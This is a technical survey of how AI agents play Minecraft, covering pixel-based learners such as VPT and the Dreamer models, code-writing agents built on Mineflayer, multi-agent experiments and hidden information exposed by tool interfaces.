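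In principle the agent can choose among 2^20 × 11², or about 127 million, actions at each tick. Many make no sense, such as walking forwards and backwards at once. Baker and colleagues cut the list to 27 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641 combinations (their paper prints 8,461, apparently a slip). The 27 covers three pairs of opposed buttons, the 10 covers the hotbar keys or none of them, the 16 covers four buttons that can each be on or off, and the 2 covers whether the mouse moves. The final 1 is the inventory button, which the agent presses alone. If the mouse moves, the network also picks one of the 121 movements.

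The network chooses whole combinations of actions because choosing each action separately can mix two sensible plans. Suppose half of all players in some situation walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop an item. A network that copies each key separately will often walk forward and drop the item, which no player did.

### Twelve thousand decisions

An agent that makes twenty decisions a second makes 12,000 in ten minutes and 72,000 in an hour. If the only reward is for a diamond at the end of ten minutes, the agent gets one number to judge all 12,000 decisions by, and most of them had little to do with the outcome.

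Delay makes this worse. In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, a reward that arrives k ticks later usually counts for only γ^k of its value, where γ is slightly below one. Baker and colleagues used γ = 0.999, so a reward one minute away keeps 30% of its value and one ten minutes away keeps about six millionths. A diamond at the end of the episode therefore has almost no influence on how the agent learns to play the first minute.

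The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Baker and colleagues rewarded fifteen kinds of item, up to and including a diamond pickaxe. They set a base value of 1 for wooden and stone items, 2 for coal and torches, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. They then divided this value by the quantity a player would need, so each of the first eight logs earned one eighth of a point.

Even with intermediate rewards, long gaps remain between rewards, because human players often need more than 10,000 actions to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond. Intermediate rewards can also mislead the agent. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs that table to make its stone pickaxe.

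### Video PreTraining: guessing the keys in other people's videos

Trial and error alone failed with this interface. Baker and colleagues trained an agent from a random network, and it never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. Human play could provide a better starting point, and VPT is built around a method for inferring which keys the players in web videos pressed.

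The team paid players $20 an hour to use a version of the game that recorded the screen and the players' inputs. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer the action at each tick from a 128-frame clip, with frames from before and after the action. The later frames make this much easier than predicting what a player is about to do. For example, if the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left. On recordings kept out of training, the network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

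Baker and colleagues then used this network to label their 70,000 hours of filtered web video, and trained a second network of about the same size to predict each action from past frames alone. This second network could play the game, and training it took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Early versions often did nothing in more than 95% of ticks, compared with 35% for people, so the team removed idle frames from the training data.

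The resulting agent could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and loot village chests. But it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further imitation training on a narrower set of recordings, in which paid players had ten minutes to build a simple house, it progressed to making stone tools.

For the diamond pickaxe, the team took a smaller version of the network, trained it further on videos of players starting new worlds, and let it practise by trial and error. It played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes over six days, using 80 graphics processors and 56,719 ordinary ones. During this stage the team added a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained policy:

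penalty = ρ × KL(π_imitation, π_current)

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action. The penalty's weight, ρ, started at 0.2 and shrank a little after every round of training, to about 0.03 by the end. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it lost the skills it had learned from video before they could earn it a reward.

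With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The paid players managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was better than these experienced players at making an iron pickaxe but much worse at making a diamond one. The agent's figures come from a single training run.

When the team skipped the stage of training on new-world videos, the agent still learned through practice to obtain furnaces and iron ore, but it never learned to smelt an ingot. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent was too unlikely to smelt one by chance for practice to reinforce the behavior.

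VPT's network received only images. The simulator also provided the inventory contents, but the team used these only to keep records and calculate rewards. Some details still differed from ordinary play. The agent could not type into the recipe search bar, the brightness was not the default, and, as in MineRL, slow computation did not count against the agent.

### DreamerV3: practising in imagination

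*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent without any human play. Its algorithm, DreamerV3, first appeared in a 2023 preprint. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a given action, and trains the agent mostly on those predictions.

The agent starts by playing the real game, badly, and storing what happens. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code. A second network learns to predict the next code from the earlier codes and actions, along with the reward and whether the episode continues. Training then moves into the model. Starting from a stored moment, a network called the actor chooses actions, and the world model predicts their results for 16 steps, less than a second of play. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow later. The algorithm combines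 these into one target for each step:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1} ]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much weight the imagined future gets relative to that estimate. At the last imagined step, R equals v. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. Because v includes rewards beyond the imagined steps, sequences of under a second can still teach the agent to work towards later rewards. Throughout training, the agent keeps playing the real game to collect new data for the model. There it takes the action the actor chooses, without looking ahead.

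Each training run used one graphics processor for nine days and 100 million game steps, or nearly 1,400 hours of play. All ten runs found at least one diamond, which no earlier method had done without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. However, the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that the trained agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The agents earned one point for each of twelve milestones and averaged 9.1 points, compared with 5.1 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

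DreamerV3 used a mixed visual and symbolic interface, though it is sometimes described as playing from pixels. Besides a 64-by-64-pixel image, it received exact counts of more than 400 kinds of item, the highest count of each so far in the episode, the item in its hand, and numbers for health, hunger and breath. It chose one of 25 actions at a time, including commands to craft items by name.

The team also changed the game so that blocks broke within a few ticks. Assuming that a block of wood takes 400 ticks to break, Hafner and colleagues calculated that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would break one with a probability of about 10^−560. With the 60 ticks that Baker and colleagues counted for a log, the probability is about 10^−84, so random actions would still almost never succeed. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting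 challenge. That is reasonable for a study of exploration and long-term goals, but DreamerV3's success in collecting diamonds doesn't show whether an agent can learn to chop down a tree at normal speed or craft with a mouse.

### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

Practising is easy for an agent in Minecraft but can be dangerous for a robot in the physical world. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set a different challenge, which was to get a diamond after training only on recordings. Their agent, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play by OpenAI's paid players and did not enter the game until the final test.

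Dreamer 4's world model produces video. In training, the researchers mix a compressed frame x with random noise n in varying proportions, (1 − τ)n + τx, and the network learns to recover the clean frame from the mixture, the preceding frames and the player's actions. To predict a new frame, the network starts from noise and cleans it up in four passes. It can generate 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a person to play inside the model with a keyboard and mouse. In a test of 16 activities, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, a human player could complete 14 inside Dreamer 4's model and 5 inside the best earlier one. The model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

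Once the model can predict video, the researchers also train it to predict the human players' actions and rewards for 20 subtasks, such as "mine log" or "place furnace". The agent then practises inside the model. The reward predictor scores each imagined attempt, and training makes actions more likely if they did better than expected and less likely if they did worse. A penalty similar to VPT's keeps the agent close to human behaviour.

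In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven (0.7%). Before the imagined practice, it made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes and never found a diamond. VPT's imitation-only agent never made a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but their figure for VPT includes video that OpenAI filtered out. OpenAI trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

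Dreamer 4 received full 640-by-360-pixel images and no inventory counts, and it crafted with the mouse. During the test, the researchers also gave the agent a plan, a fixed list of 25 instructions with quantities, starting with ten logs, twenty planks and one crafting table. They do not say what triggered the move from one instruction to the next. If a program checked the inventory to decide, the agent indirectly received information about the game's state.

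The list of subtasks made a large difference. An imitation-only version of Dreamer 4 trained without subtasks made a stone pickaxe in 38% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 0.1%, compared with 89% and 17% for the version that followed the list. The version without the list is the fairer comparison with VPT, which also had no list, and it still made a wooden pickaxe in 77% of episodes. So Dreamer 4's method is an improvement at controlling the game, but its full results are not evidence that it can work out what to do next.

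| | VPT with practice | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 | 640 × 360 |
| Other inputs | none | item counts, held item, health, hunger, breath | current instruction from a fixed list |
| Crafting | by mouse | by named command | by mouse |
| Block breaking | normal | accelerated | normal |
| Human play used | 70,000 hours of web video, about 2,000 hours with recorded keys | none | 2,541 hours with recorded keys |
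| Practice in the game | about 194,000 hours | about 1,400 hours | none |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The diamond rates in the bottom row do not give a fair ranking of the three methods. VPT has by far the highest rate, in the shortest episodes, but it had about 140 times as much practice as DreamerV3 and was also trained on the videos. The gap between 0.4% and 0.7% means little, because the other two agents had different inputs, controls and time limits.

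### A language model on top

VPT cannot follow instructions. Baker and colleagues trained it on video captions so that a sentence such as "I am going to build a house" would steer it, but the effect was weak. STEVE-1, released in 2023, adapted VPT to follow short written instructions such as "collect wood", but it cannot infer that making an iron pickaxe requires collecting wood first.

JARVIS-1 (2023) and Optimus-1 (2024) added a language model that breaks a goal into steps and passes them one at a time to a visual controller, which presses the keys. If a step fails, the language model can revise the plan, and both systems keep a memory of earlier attempts for it to use. The language model can draw on crafting recipes from its training data but is usually too slow to make twenty decisions a second, while the controller is fast enough but has no long-term goal. If the surrounding software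 gives the language model the inventory as a list, the system's interface is mixed rather than strictly visual, even though the controller receives only pixels.

The design also needs something to decide when each step is finished, and that decision can be wrong. Sano and Itoga (2026), in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)*, studied this decision in Minecraft with a controller that takes twenty keyboard and mouse actions a second. An agent that switches to the next step too early may walk away from a tree before the log has dropped, and one that switches too late wastes time or undoes its work. These errors add up over a long task. Getting through the twelve milestones to a diamond involves eleven switches, so a system that makes each one correctly 95% of the time will get all eleven right in only 57% of runs.

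Sano and Itoga trained one network to predict both the next action and how close the agent is to finishing the current step, from one second before completion to one second after. At each tick, the system turns the second prediction into a score:

s_t = sum over y of max(0, 20 − |d_y|) × p_t(y)

Here p_t(y) is the probability the network gives to each possible position y, and d_y is the distance of that position from the moment of completion, in ticks. The score is high when the network puts most of its probability near that moment. The system adds up the scores for the last few ticks and moves to the next step when the total passes a threshold, which is the same for every task. The network also uses its predicted position in the step to select its next action, so that its behaviour stays steady through the switch. Sano and Itoga found that the method improved success on two-step tasks, including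 how often the second step succeeded after the first had. Their tasks are much shorter than the route to a diamond, so the results do not show how well the method works over eleven switches.

OpenHA, a 2025 paper that introduces a set of open-source Minecraft agents, compares several forms the upper level's instructions could take, such as sentences, screen positions or names of skills. It finds that the best form depends on the task. It then trains a single model to write out an intermediate instruction before choosing its keys, so that one network does both jobs.

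Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which is built on the company's Gemini language model, follows instructions in many three-dimensional games. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes tests in two games that the team had kept out of the agent's training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. The Minecraft tests used a selection of MineDojo tasks. SIMA 2 completed some non-trivial tasks and did better in both games than its predecessor, SIMA 1, which struggled. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person playing such a game for the first time.

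The comparison with a new player is generous to the agent, because Gemini's training text very probably includes Minecraft guides. The test is good evidence that skills such as walking, aiming and using menus carry over from other games, but weaker evidence that the agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. General-purpose models with no special training in games can now play from screenshots too (see the section on changing the interface).

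### Failing before the hard part

The visual interface is the right choice for testing perception and motor control, such as whether an agent can recognise a tree, hold a button long enough or drag an item to the right slot. A symbolic interface does these things for the agent. The visual interface also suits the study of exploration from scratch, as long as the agent has no human recordings to copy. VPT's failure from a random start shows how hard such exploration is with unmodified controls, and DreamerV3 shows how much easier it becomes when blocks break quickly and crafting takes one command.

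Planning is much harder to test this way, because an agent has to get through the early steps before its later decisions matter. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in about 290 of its 1,000 episodes, so the other 710 provide no evidence about whether it can find diamonds. It found diamonds in about one in forty of the episodes where it had the pickaxe. VPT with practice did so in about one in four, despite having much less time. The overall diamond rates, 0.7% for Dreamer 4 and almost 20% for VPT with practice, reflect both this difference and how often each agent made the pickaxe.

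The same problem affects agents in which a language model plans and a separate controller acts. A perfect plan and a useless one score the same if the controller cannot collect the first log. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit, described in the section on scoring, in which early failures at collecting wood and crafting often left later abilities unobserved. Researchers can test the later steps by starting the agent with the tools it would otherwise have to make, or by giving the same planner a more reliable way to act. Many have done the latter, replacing the keyboard and mouse with text commands and programs.

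## Playing through text and code

Many language-model agents play Minecraft through a purely symbolic interface, usually by writing short programs for the JavaScript library Mineflayer. Agents with this interface have progressed far beyond obtaining a diamond, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a team of four had killed the Ender Dragon.

### How Mineflayer connects to the game

The game on a player's computer draws the scene from the packets that the server sends. Mineflayer logs in to the server as a player but does not draw the scene. It keeps the packets' contents in memory, where a program can read them, and translates the program's commands into the packets that an ordinary player's computer would send.

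According to the documentation for PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* library, a program can make such a player, usually called a bot, find blocks, move, fight, manage its inventory, craft, dig, build and chat. Mineflayer contains no strategy, so a bot takes no action unless a program directs it.

A text observation is the part of the data that the experimenter's software passes to the language model. It usually includes the bot's position, health, hunger and inventory, the time of day, and the names and positions of some nearby blocks and creatures. The full data would run to millions of blocks, so either the software summarises them or the model writes programs to look up the relevant details. Two agents that both use Mineflayer may therefore receive quite different information.

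### Mining one block of iron ore

To carry out an instruction such as "mine the nearest iron ore", the program first gives the library a block name and a maximum distance, and the library searches the chunks that the server has already sent. A typical tool built on this call, Glama's *find block*, has a default range of 16 blocks in every direction, which covers about 17,000 blocks. The game stores each 16-by-16-by-16 section of a chunk with a list of the kinds of block in it, so the search can skip every section whose list has no iron ore. PrismarineJS says the search takes milliseconds. It returns exact coordinates, even if the ore lies behind ten metres of rock.

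The program then has to choose a target. The library returns the ore nearest in a straight line, which is a bad choice if a lava lake lies in between. A more robust program retrieves several candidates and compares them. It also checks the bot's tools, because iron ore broken with a wooden pickaxe yields nothing.

Planning the route is usually the job of a plugin, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, which takes a goal and moves the bot there without further instructions. It uses a standard method called A* search. From all the positions n it has considered so far, it repeatedly extends the one with the lowest value of

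f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the moves from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The moves include walking and jumping and, if the program allows it, digging through blocks or placing blocks to stand on.

Once the bot is within reach, it turns to the ore and reports to the server that it has started digging. It waits for the time the game requires, then reports that it has finished. With a suitable tool, the wait in ticks is 30 × hardness ÷ tool speed, rounded up. Iron ore has a hardness of 3 and a stone pickaxe a speed of 4, so the wait is 23 ticks. The same formula gives 60 ticks for a log and a bare hand. In the examples in Tessl's *world interaction*, a guide to the library, one `dig` command does all of this.

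Suppose an agent that is already holding a stone pickaxe writes this program:

```javascript
const ore = bot.findBlock({
  matching: block => block.name === "iron_ore",
  maxDistance: 32
})
if (!ore) return "No iron ore within 32 blocks"
const { x, y, z } = ore.position
await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalNear(x, y, z, 3))
await bot.dig(ore)
return "Dug iron_ore at " + ore.position
```

The harness runs it, adds a summary of the bot's state and returns this text:

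```
Dug iron_ore at (113, 15, -38)
Position (111, 16, -40)   Health 17/20   Food 14/20
Inventory: stone_pickaxe 1, cobblestone 23, torch 6
Nearby: zombie, 9 blocks away
```

The program ran without an error, but the inventory contains no iron. The ore dropped an item on the ground when it broke, and the bot stopped three blocks away, too far to pick it up. The model has to detect that the iron is missing, decide whether to deal with the zombie first, and write a second program that moves the bot to the item.

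### Voyager's loop

The best-known agent of this kind is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its only final goal is to discover as many different things as possible, and it repeats a four-step loop.

The loop begins with a prompt that describes the agent's surroundings, its inventory, and the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 then proposes a new task within the agent's reach, such as mining iron when the agent has just made a stone pickaxe.

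GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt includes the five stored programs that look most relevant, so the model can call them instead of rewriting the same steps.

Next, the harness runs the function and returns what went wrong. Some feedback comes from the game, such as a message that the agent needs seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. Some comes from JavaScript, as when the model tries to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist. A separate call to GPT-4 then checks from the agent's state whether the task is complete, and suggests a correction if it is not. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.

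If the task succeeds, Voyager stores the program with a short description. It finds the program later by comparing the meaning of that description with a new task. The language model never changes, so everything the agent learns is in this library of programs.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the next-best method Wang and colleagues tested. It made diamond tools in one of three runs. Removing the check for success reduced the number of items by 73%, and putting tasks in random order reduced it by 93%, so choosing the next task well mattered even more than catching mistakes.

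However, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager ready-made functions for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting instead of starting it from Mineflayer's basic commands, so the model could smelt iron with one call. They also paused the game while GPT-4 wrote code. Voyager's results are good evidence that a model can choose tasks and combine programs, but they don't show whether it could have written the basic programs itself.

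### How much help to give

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) went further in the same direction by having the language model write no code. The model breaks a goal into smaller goals using crafting recipes and text from the Minecraft Wiki, then picks from a short list of actions, such as exploring, mining and crafting, which hand-written scripts carry out. The agent got a diamond in 67.5% of attempts, compared with almost 20% for VPT, and eventually obtained all 262 items that Zhu and colleagues counted in the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape.

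Those numbers come from a much narrower test than VPT's. Scripts operate the crafting grid reliably and the recipes list what each item requires, so the model only has to put the steps in order and recover when something goes wrong. However, the agent located objects with simulated rays that stop at the first solid block, so unlike a Mineflayer search, it could not find a diamond behind rock.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing language models that connects them to twelve video games through one standard interface. In Minecraft, the model receives its position, inventory, health, nearby blocks and the type of landscape, and writes JavaScript for Mineflayer. Its task is to craft a given item, and it is scored only on whether the item ends up in the inventory. This check is simple and hard to dispute, but a model that was one ingot short gets the same score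 as one that never found a tree. Park and colleagues tested fifteen models across all twelve games and found that proprietary models did much better than open ones.

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents Mineflayer's basic commands and route planning but no ready-made routines for gathering, smelting or building a shelter. Each group has three agents, which play in separate copies of the same world and never meet. At dawn the game pauses, and each agent writes down what it has learned. Personal notes, such as where an agent left a chest, stay private. Programs go to the whole group immediately. Every two days, a language model merges the agents' general lessons into a shared collection, combining duplicates and resolving contradictions.

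Each run lasted 30 game days, or ten hours of game time, on hard difficulty. Agents kept their belongings when they died. Yuan and colleagues ran each method ten times with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Method | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents that entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, rebuilt | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | none |
| Echo, which adapts past successes to new tasks | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | none |
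| Same agent without memory or sharing | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | none |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The rebuilt Voyager died about once every two and a half minutes, and most of these deaths repeated an earlier one in nearly the same place. It used the same bare interface as the other methods, so the result suggests that the original depended heavily on its ready-made functions. But the rebuilt version also used a different language model and ran under different rules, and either could explain part of the drop in performance.

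OpenKAGE's lead is clearest late in the game. Across four language models, none of the 120 agents without memory or sharing obtained obsidian, the material for the Nether portal, while some OpenKAGE agents did with every model. The results for diamond tools are less consistent. With hy4-preview, 29 of 30 agents made them without the shared knowledge and only 13 did with it, though deaths fell from 47.0 to 15.6 per agent. With Kimi-K3, the number of agents that made diamond tools fell from 15 to 10. Collected advice may make some models more cautious and therefore slower.

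More than 60% of the agents' calls to stored programs were to programs that another agent had written, and with DeepSeek's model 94% of those calls succeeded. Yuan and colleagues count a call as successful if it returns without an error, so a call to the iron-ore program above would also count.

Every run used world seed 7, which makes the comparison fair because all the methods faced the same landscape. The ranking might not hold in a world where lava or iron is harder to find. The fixed seed also weakens the study's most interesting result. Yuan and colleagues gave the knowledge from one group to new agents running on a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven of those nine agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without it. Because the new agents played in the same world, some of the lessons may have worked better there than they would elsewhere.

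### Four agents against the dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the longest route through the game that agents have completed with so little help. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode. The agents had Mineflayer, its pathfinding plugin, a shared memory and the game's chat, but received no strategy, roles or ready-made skills. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger cannot kill a player.

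Each agent wrote a program, ran it, read the text that came back and wrote the next one, while the game kept running. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Each agent had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, its bot mostly stood still while the model read the output and wrote the next program.

Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute, and the team settled into roles. Within two hours, the team had iron tools, diamonds and a lit Nether portal. Bringing back blaze powder took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions. To collect pearls, the other three built shelters two blocks high. Endermen came to the shelters but could not get in because they are almost three blocks tall.

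The agents then had to find the stronghold. Each thrown eye gives a starting point p and a direction u, and the stronghold should lie near the place where two such lines cross:

p₁ + t₁u₁ = p₂ + t₂u₂

Each position has an east–west and a north–south coordinate, so this gives two equations with two unknowns, the distances t₁ and t₂. janesick wrote a program that recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and solved the equations. The result, calculated over a distance of 1.3 kilometres, was 43 metres from the portal room. The team nearly lost all twelve eyes on the way there when auratian drowned. Two agents told a third, bulicame, exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

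The portal to the dragon's islands opened after 13 hours and 17 minutes, and the fight took more than half of the run. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. Healing crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals by climbing stacks of dirt. Game guides explain the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues say the model knows a great deal about Minecraft, so the agents evidently did not always use that knowledge when they needed it.

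The dragon died after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had run 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and sent each other 229 messages. They had died 605 times, mostly to monsters, or about once every eleven minutes per player. Some deaths were deliberate. At one point all four agents jumped into the void because the dragon was stuck and the game would reset it once the area was empty. Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost up to the win at about $520 at the model's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

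A fifth agent, the Observer, watched the run without playing. Its instructions were to check the players' claims against the records, report any cheating or invented results, and step in only if the equipment failed. It reported no cheating, and the researchers found none when they reviewed a sample of the logs. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it might share their blind spots. The game server recorded the win, and none of the programs used a server command, so the win does not depend on the Observer's judgement.

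The agents also had web search. None of their programs made a network request, and no web source appears in the chat or the Observer's report. This is fairly good, though indirect, evidence that the agents did not look up a guide during the run.

Faldor and colleagues state several limits. They describe a single run, the first they launched, so it does not show how often the method would succeed. The model had learned about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training, so the run does not test whether it could master an unfamiliar game. Mineflayer also gave the agents exact data about blocks behind solid rock and about the dragon's internal state, including a number for its current phase of behaviour. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

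DeepMind's team says that, to its knowledge, this was the first run in which AI agents completed Minecraft on their own from start to finish, using only the standard Mineflayer library and without a world scouted in advance. The team cites two community projects that had already reported killing the dragon under different conditions. AI Bengineering, in a run dated 15 September 2026, used a single agent based on Claude Opus 5. It played on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy, but had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other project, by R. Malde, paired a planning model with a second model that selected actions. It used a fixed world chosen for fast play and the Peaceful setting, which removes nearly all monsters. DeepMind's team was therefore not the first to kill the dragon, but its agents had much less help from human-written tools.

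### Groups of agents

Bots that do not render the game's graphics need little computing power, so one server can hold dozens of them, and they can talk to each other in text. This has made Minecraft convenient for studying how groups of agents behave.

The company Altera ran some of the largest experiments. *Project Sid* (2024) reports that its agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* describes groups of tens to thousands of agents. The language models behind such agents were trained on a great deal of text about priests, traders and elections, so it is hard to tell whether agents acting out these roles have solved a problem in their world or are repeating patterns from that text.

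In 2025, White, Nottingham and colleagues used MINDcraft, a platform that gives several language models tools for controlling Mineflayer bots, to test agents on joint cooking, crafting and construction tasks. Success in these tasks is easier to define than in a simulated society. Communication was the main bottleneck, and performance fell by as much as 15% when agents had to explain detailed plans to each other.

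In autumn 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, tried a much looser task. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), they put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours and told them to "build a thriving civilization". The agents had a directory of names, private messages and a shared computer for files.

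The agents cut down almost every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. Then night fell, and 22 agents died in the first twenty minutes. Agents that died lost only the items they were carrying, but both the survivors and the respawned agents grew steadily more cautious. They crowded into shelters, rationed food through a written ledger and issued permits. After the third night their leader, Ada, told them to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks". 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that four agents spent eleven minutes deciding who would fertilise one wheat field.

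Ada became leader because her name came first in the directory. The researchers could test how much the order mattered by shuffling the list and rerunning the trial, but a single run cannot show whether a result reflects the agents' tendencies or an arbitrary detail of the set-up.

The 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, or nearly 40 an hour each, while each of DeepMind's four sent about two an hour. The 50 agents also died far less often, about once per agent every four and a half hours of play. The two trials differed in model, harness, group size and goal, so the contrast does not show that frequent messaging makes agents cautious. The difference in goals is one plausible explanation. A team trying to kill a dragon can easily tell whether it has succeeded, and it can fail hundreds of times before it does. Nobody told the 50 agents how to measure a thriving civilisation, and survival was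 the part they could easily check.

Y Combinator also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents at Bed Wars, a team game in which each side defends a bed. According to 快科技, a fault in the tools stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared a workaround, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Persistence with faulty software is useful to measure, but it is a different ability from skill at Bed Wars.

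### Planning without seeing

The symbolic interface largely removes the early failures that made planning hard to study in agents that play from pixels. DeepMind's agents reached every stage of the game, so researchers can see that they planned the stronghold search well and overlooked the crystals for hours. The records are also unusually easy to examine because every program, message and note is text. Researchers can trace a lesson from the agent that learned it to the agents that used it. OpenKAGE's comparison of agents with and without shared knowledge would be far harder with networks that store what they have learned as millions of numbers.

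These tests still measure more than planning. About a quarter of the programs in DeepMind's run contained a workaround for a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, which an agent had discovered in the first twenty minutes. A model that plans equally well but knows less JavaScript would have scored worse. Researchers who want to isolate planning can supply reliable ready-made actions, as *Ghost in the Minecraft* did, but then they no longer test whether the agent can build its own tools.

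An agent playing through text and code no longer needs visual perception or aiming, and it can explore more easily because a search covers every loaded block at once. A model that needs ten seconds to think can still react within a tick by leaving a small program running. DeepMind's agents wrote one that kept a drowning bot afloat.

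## Hidden facts that tools reveal to the agent

A Mineflayer search also returns buried ore, so an agent that uses it can dig straight to a diamond it has never seen. A human player would have to explore caves or dig tunnels until ore came into view, which is most of the work of finding a diamond. Both get the same item and the same score, so the score does not show whether the agent found the diamond by exploring.

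Researchers use the term privileged information for facts that the interface supplies but a human player in the same place could not perceive. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this information in Minecraft by changing only which facts the interface could use, while keeping the language models, tools and worlds the same. Three mid-sized models obtained a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs when the interface could use only what the agent had seen or touched, and in 76% to 94% when it could use every block the server had sent.

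Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem with PointGoal navigation, a task in which a simulated robot has to reach given coordinates in a building. Agents had nearly solved it with a perfect GPS and compass, but most of the difficulty returned when researchers removed them. The GPS and compass were at least listed among the robot's sensors, whereas in Minecraft the extra help can be built into a command such as "mine this kind of block", where a reader of the results may never notice it.

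### Three routes for hidden facts

When a model writes `mineBlock("diamond_ore")`, it decides to go after a diamond, but the code behind the command decides which one and how to reach it. Yi and colleagues therefore count the tools as part of the agent's policy. They distinguish three routes by which facts about the world can enter:

- **Push:** the harness sends facts without a request, such as a list of nearby blocks in every prompt.
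- **Query:** the model asks about the world, for example whether there is iron nearby.
- **Tool:** the code behind an action reads the world while it runs, and may report what it found.

They then read the published code of earlier systems, without running it, to check whether each route was limited to what the agent could perceive.

| System | Push | Query | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, JARVIS-1 | limited | none | none |
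| Voyager | open | open | open |
| ADAM | limited | none | open |
| MineLand | limited | open | open |
| MP5 | limited | limited | open |
| EviCraft, strict setting | limited | limited | limited |

VPT and JARVIS-1 use a neural network to find the target on the screen, so they have no tool that could look up a hidden block. For the agents in the middle of the table, researchers noticed the problem and fixed part of it.

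Yu and Lu (2024) objected to "omniscient" data, so in *ADAM* they removed coordinates, the names of surrounding blocks and the type of landscape from the model's prompt. A second model describes screenshots instead. When the task was to find a river, Voyager succeeded in two of three attempts with the data and in none without it, while ADAM succeeded in two of three using screenshots. Three attempts are too few to measure the effect, but they suggest that supplying these facts in the prompt can determine whether an agent succeeds at such a task. However, ADAM acts through code taken from Voyager that searches loaded chunks up to 32 blocks away, so its command to gather iron can lead it to ore that has not appeared in any screenshot.

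Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024) limited how far agents in *MineLand* could see and hear, so that groups of them would have to talk to each other. They complained that Voyager could "cheat" by getting the location of a target it had not seen. They say their own agent does not have this shortcut, and it found diamonds in two of six attempts. However, Yi and colleagues found that in the published code, only an instruction in the prompt limits the model to looking up blocks in view, while the tools search loaded chunks up to 48 blocks away.

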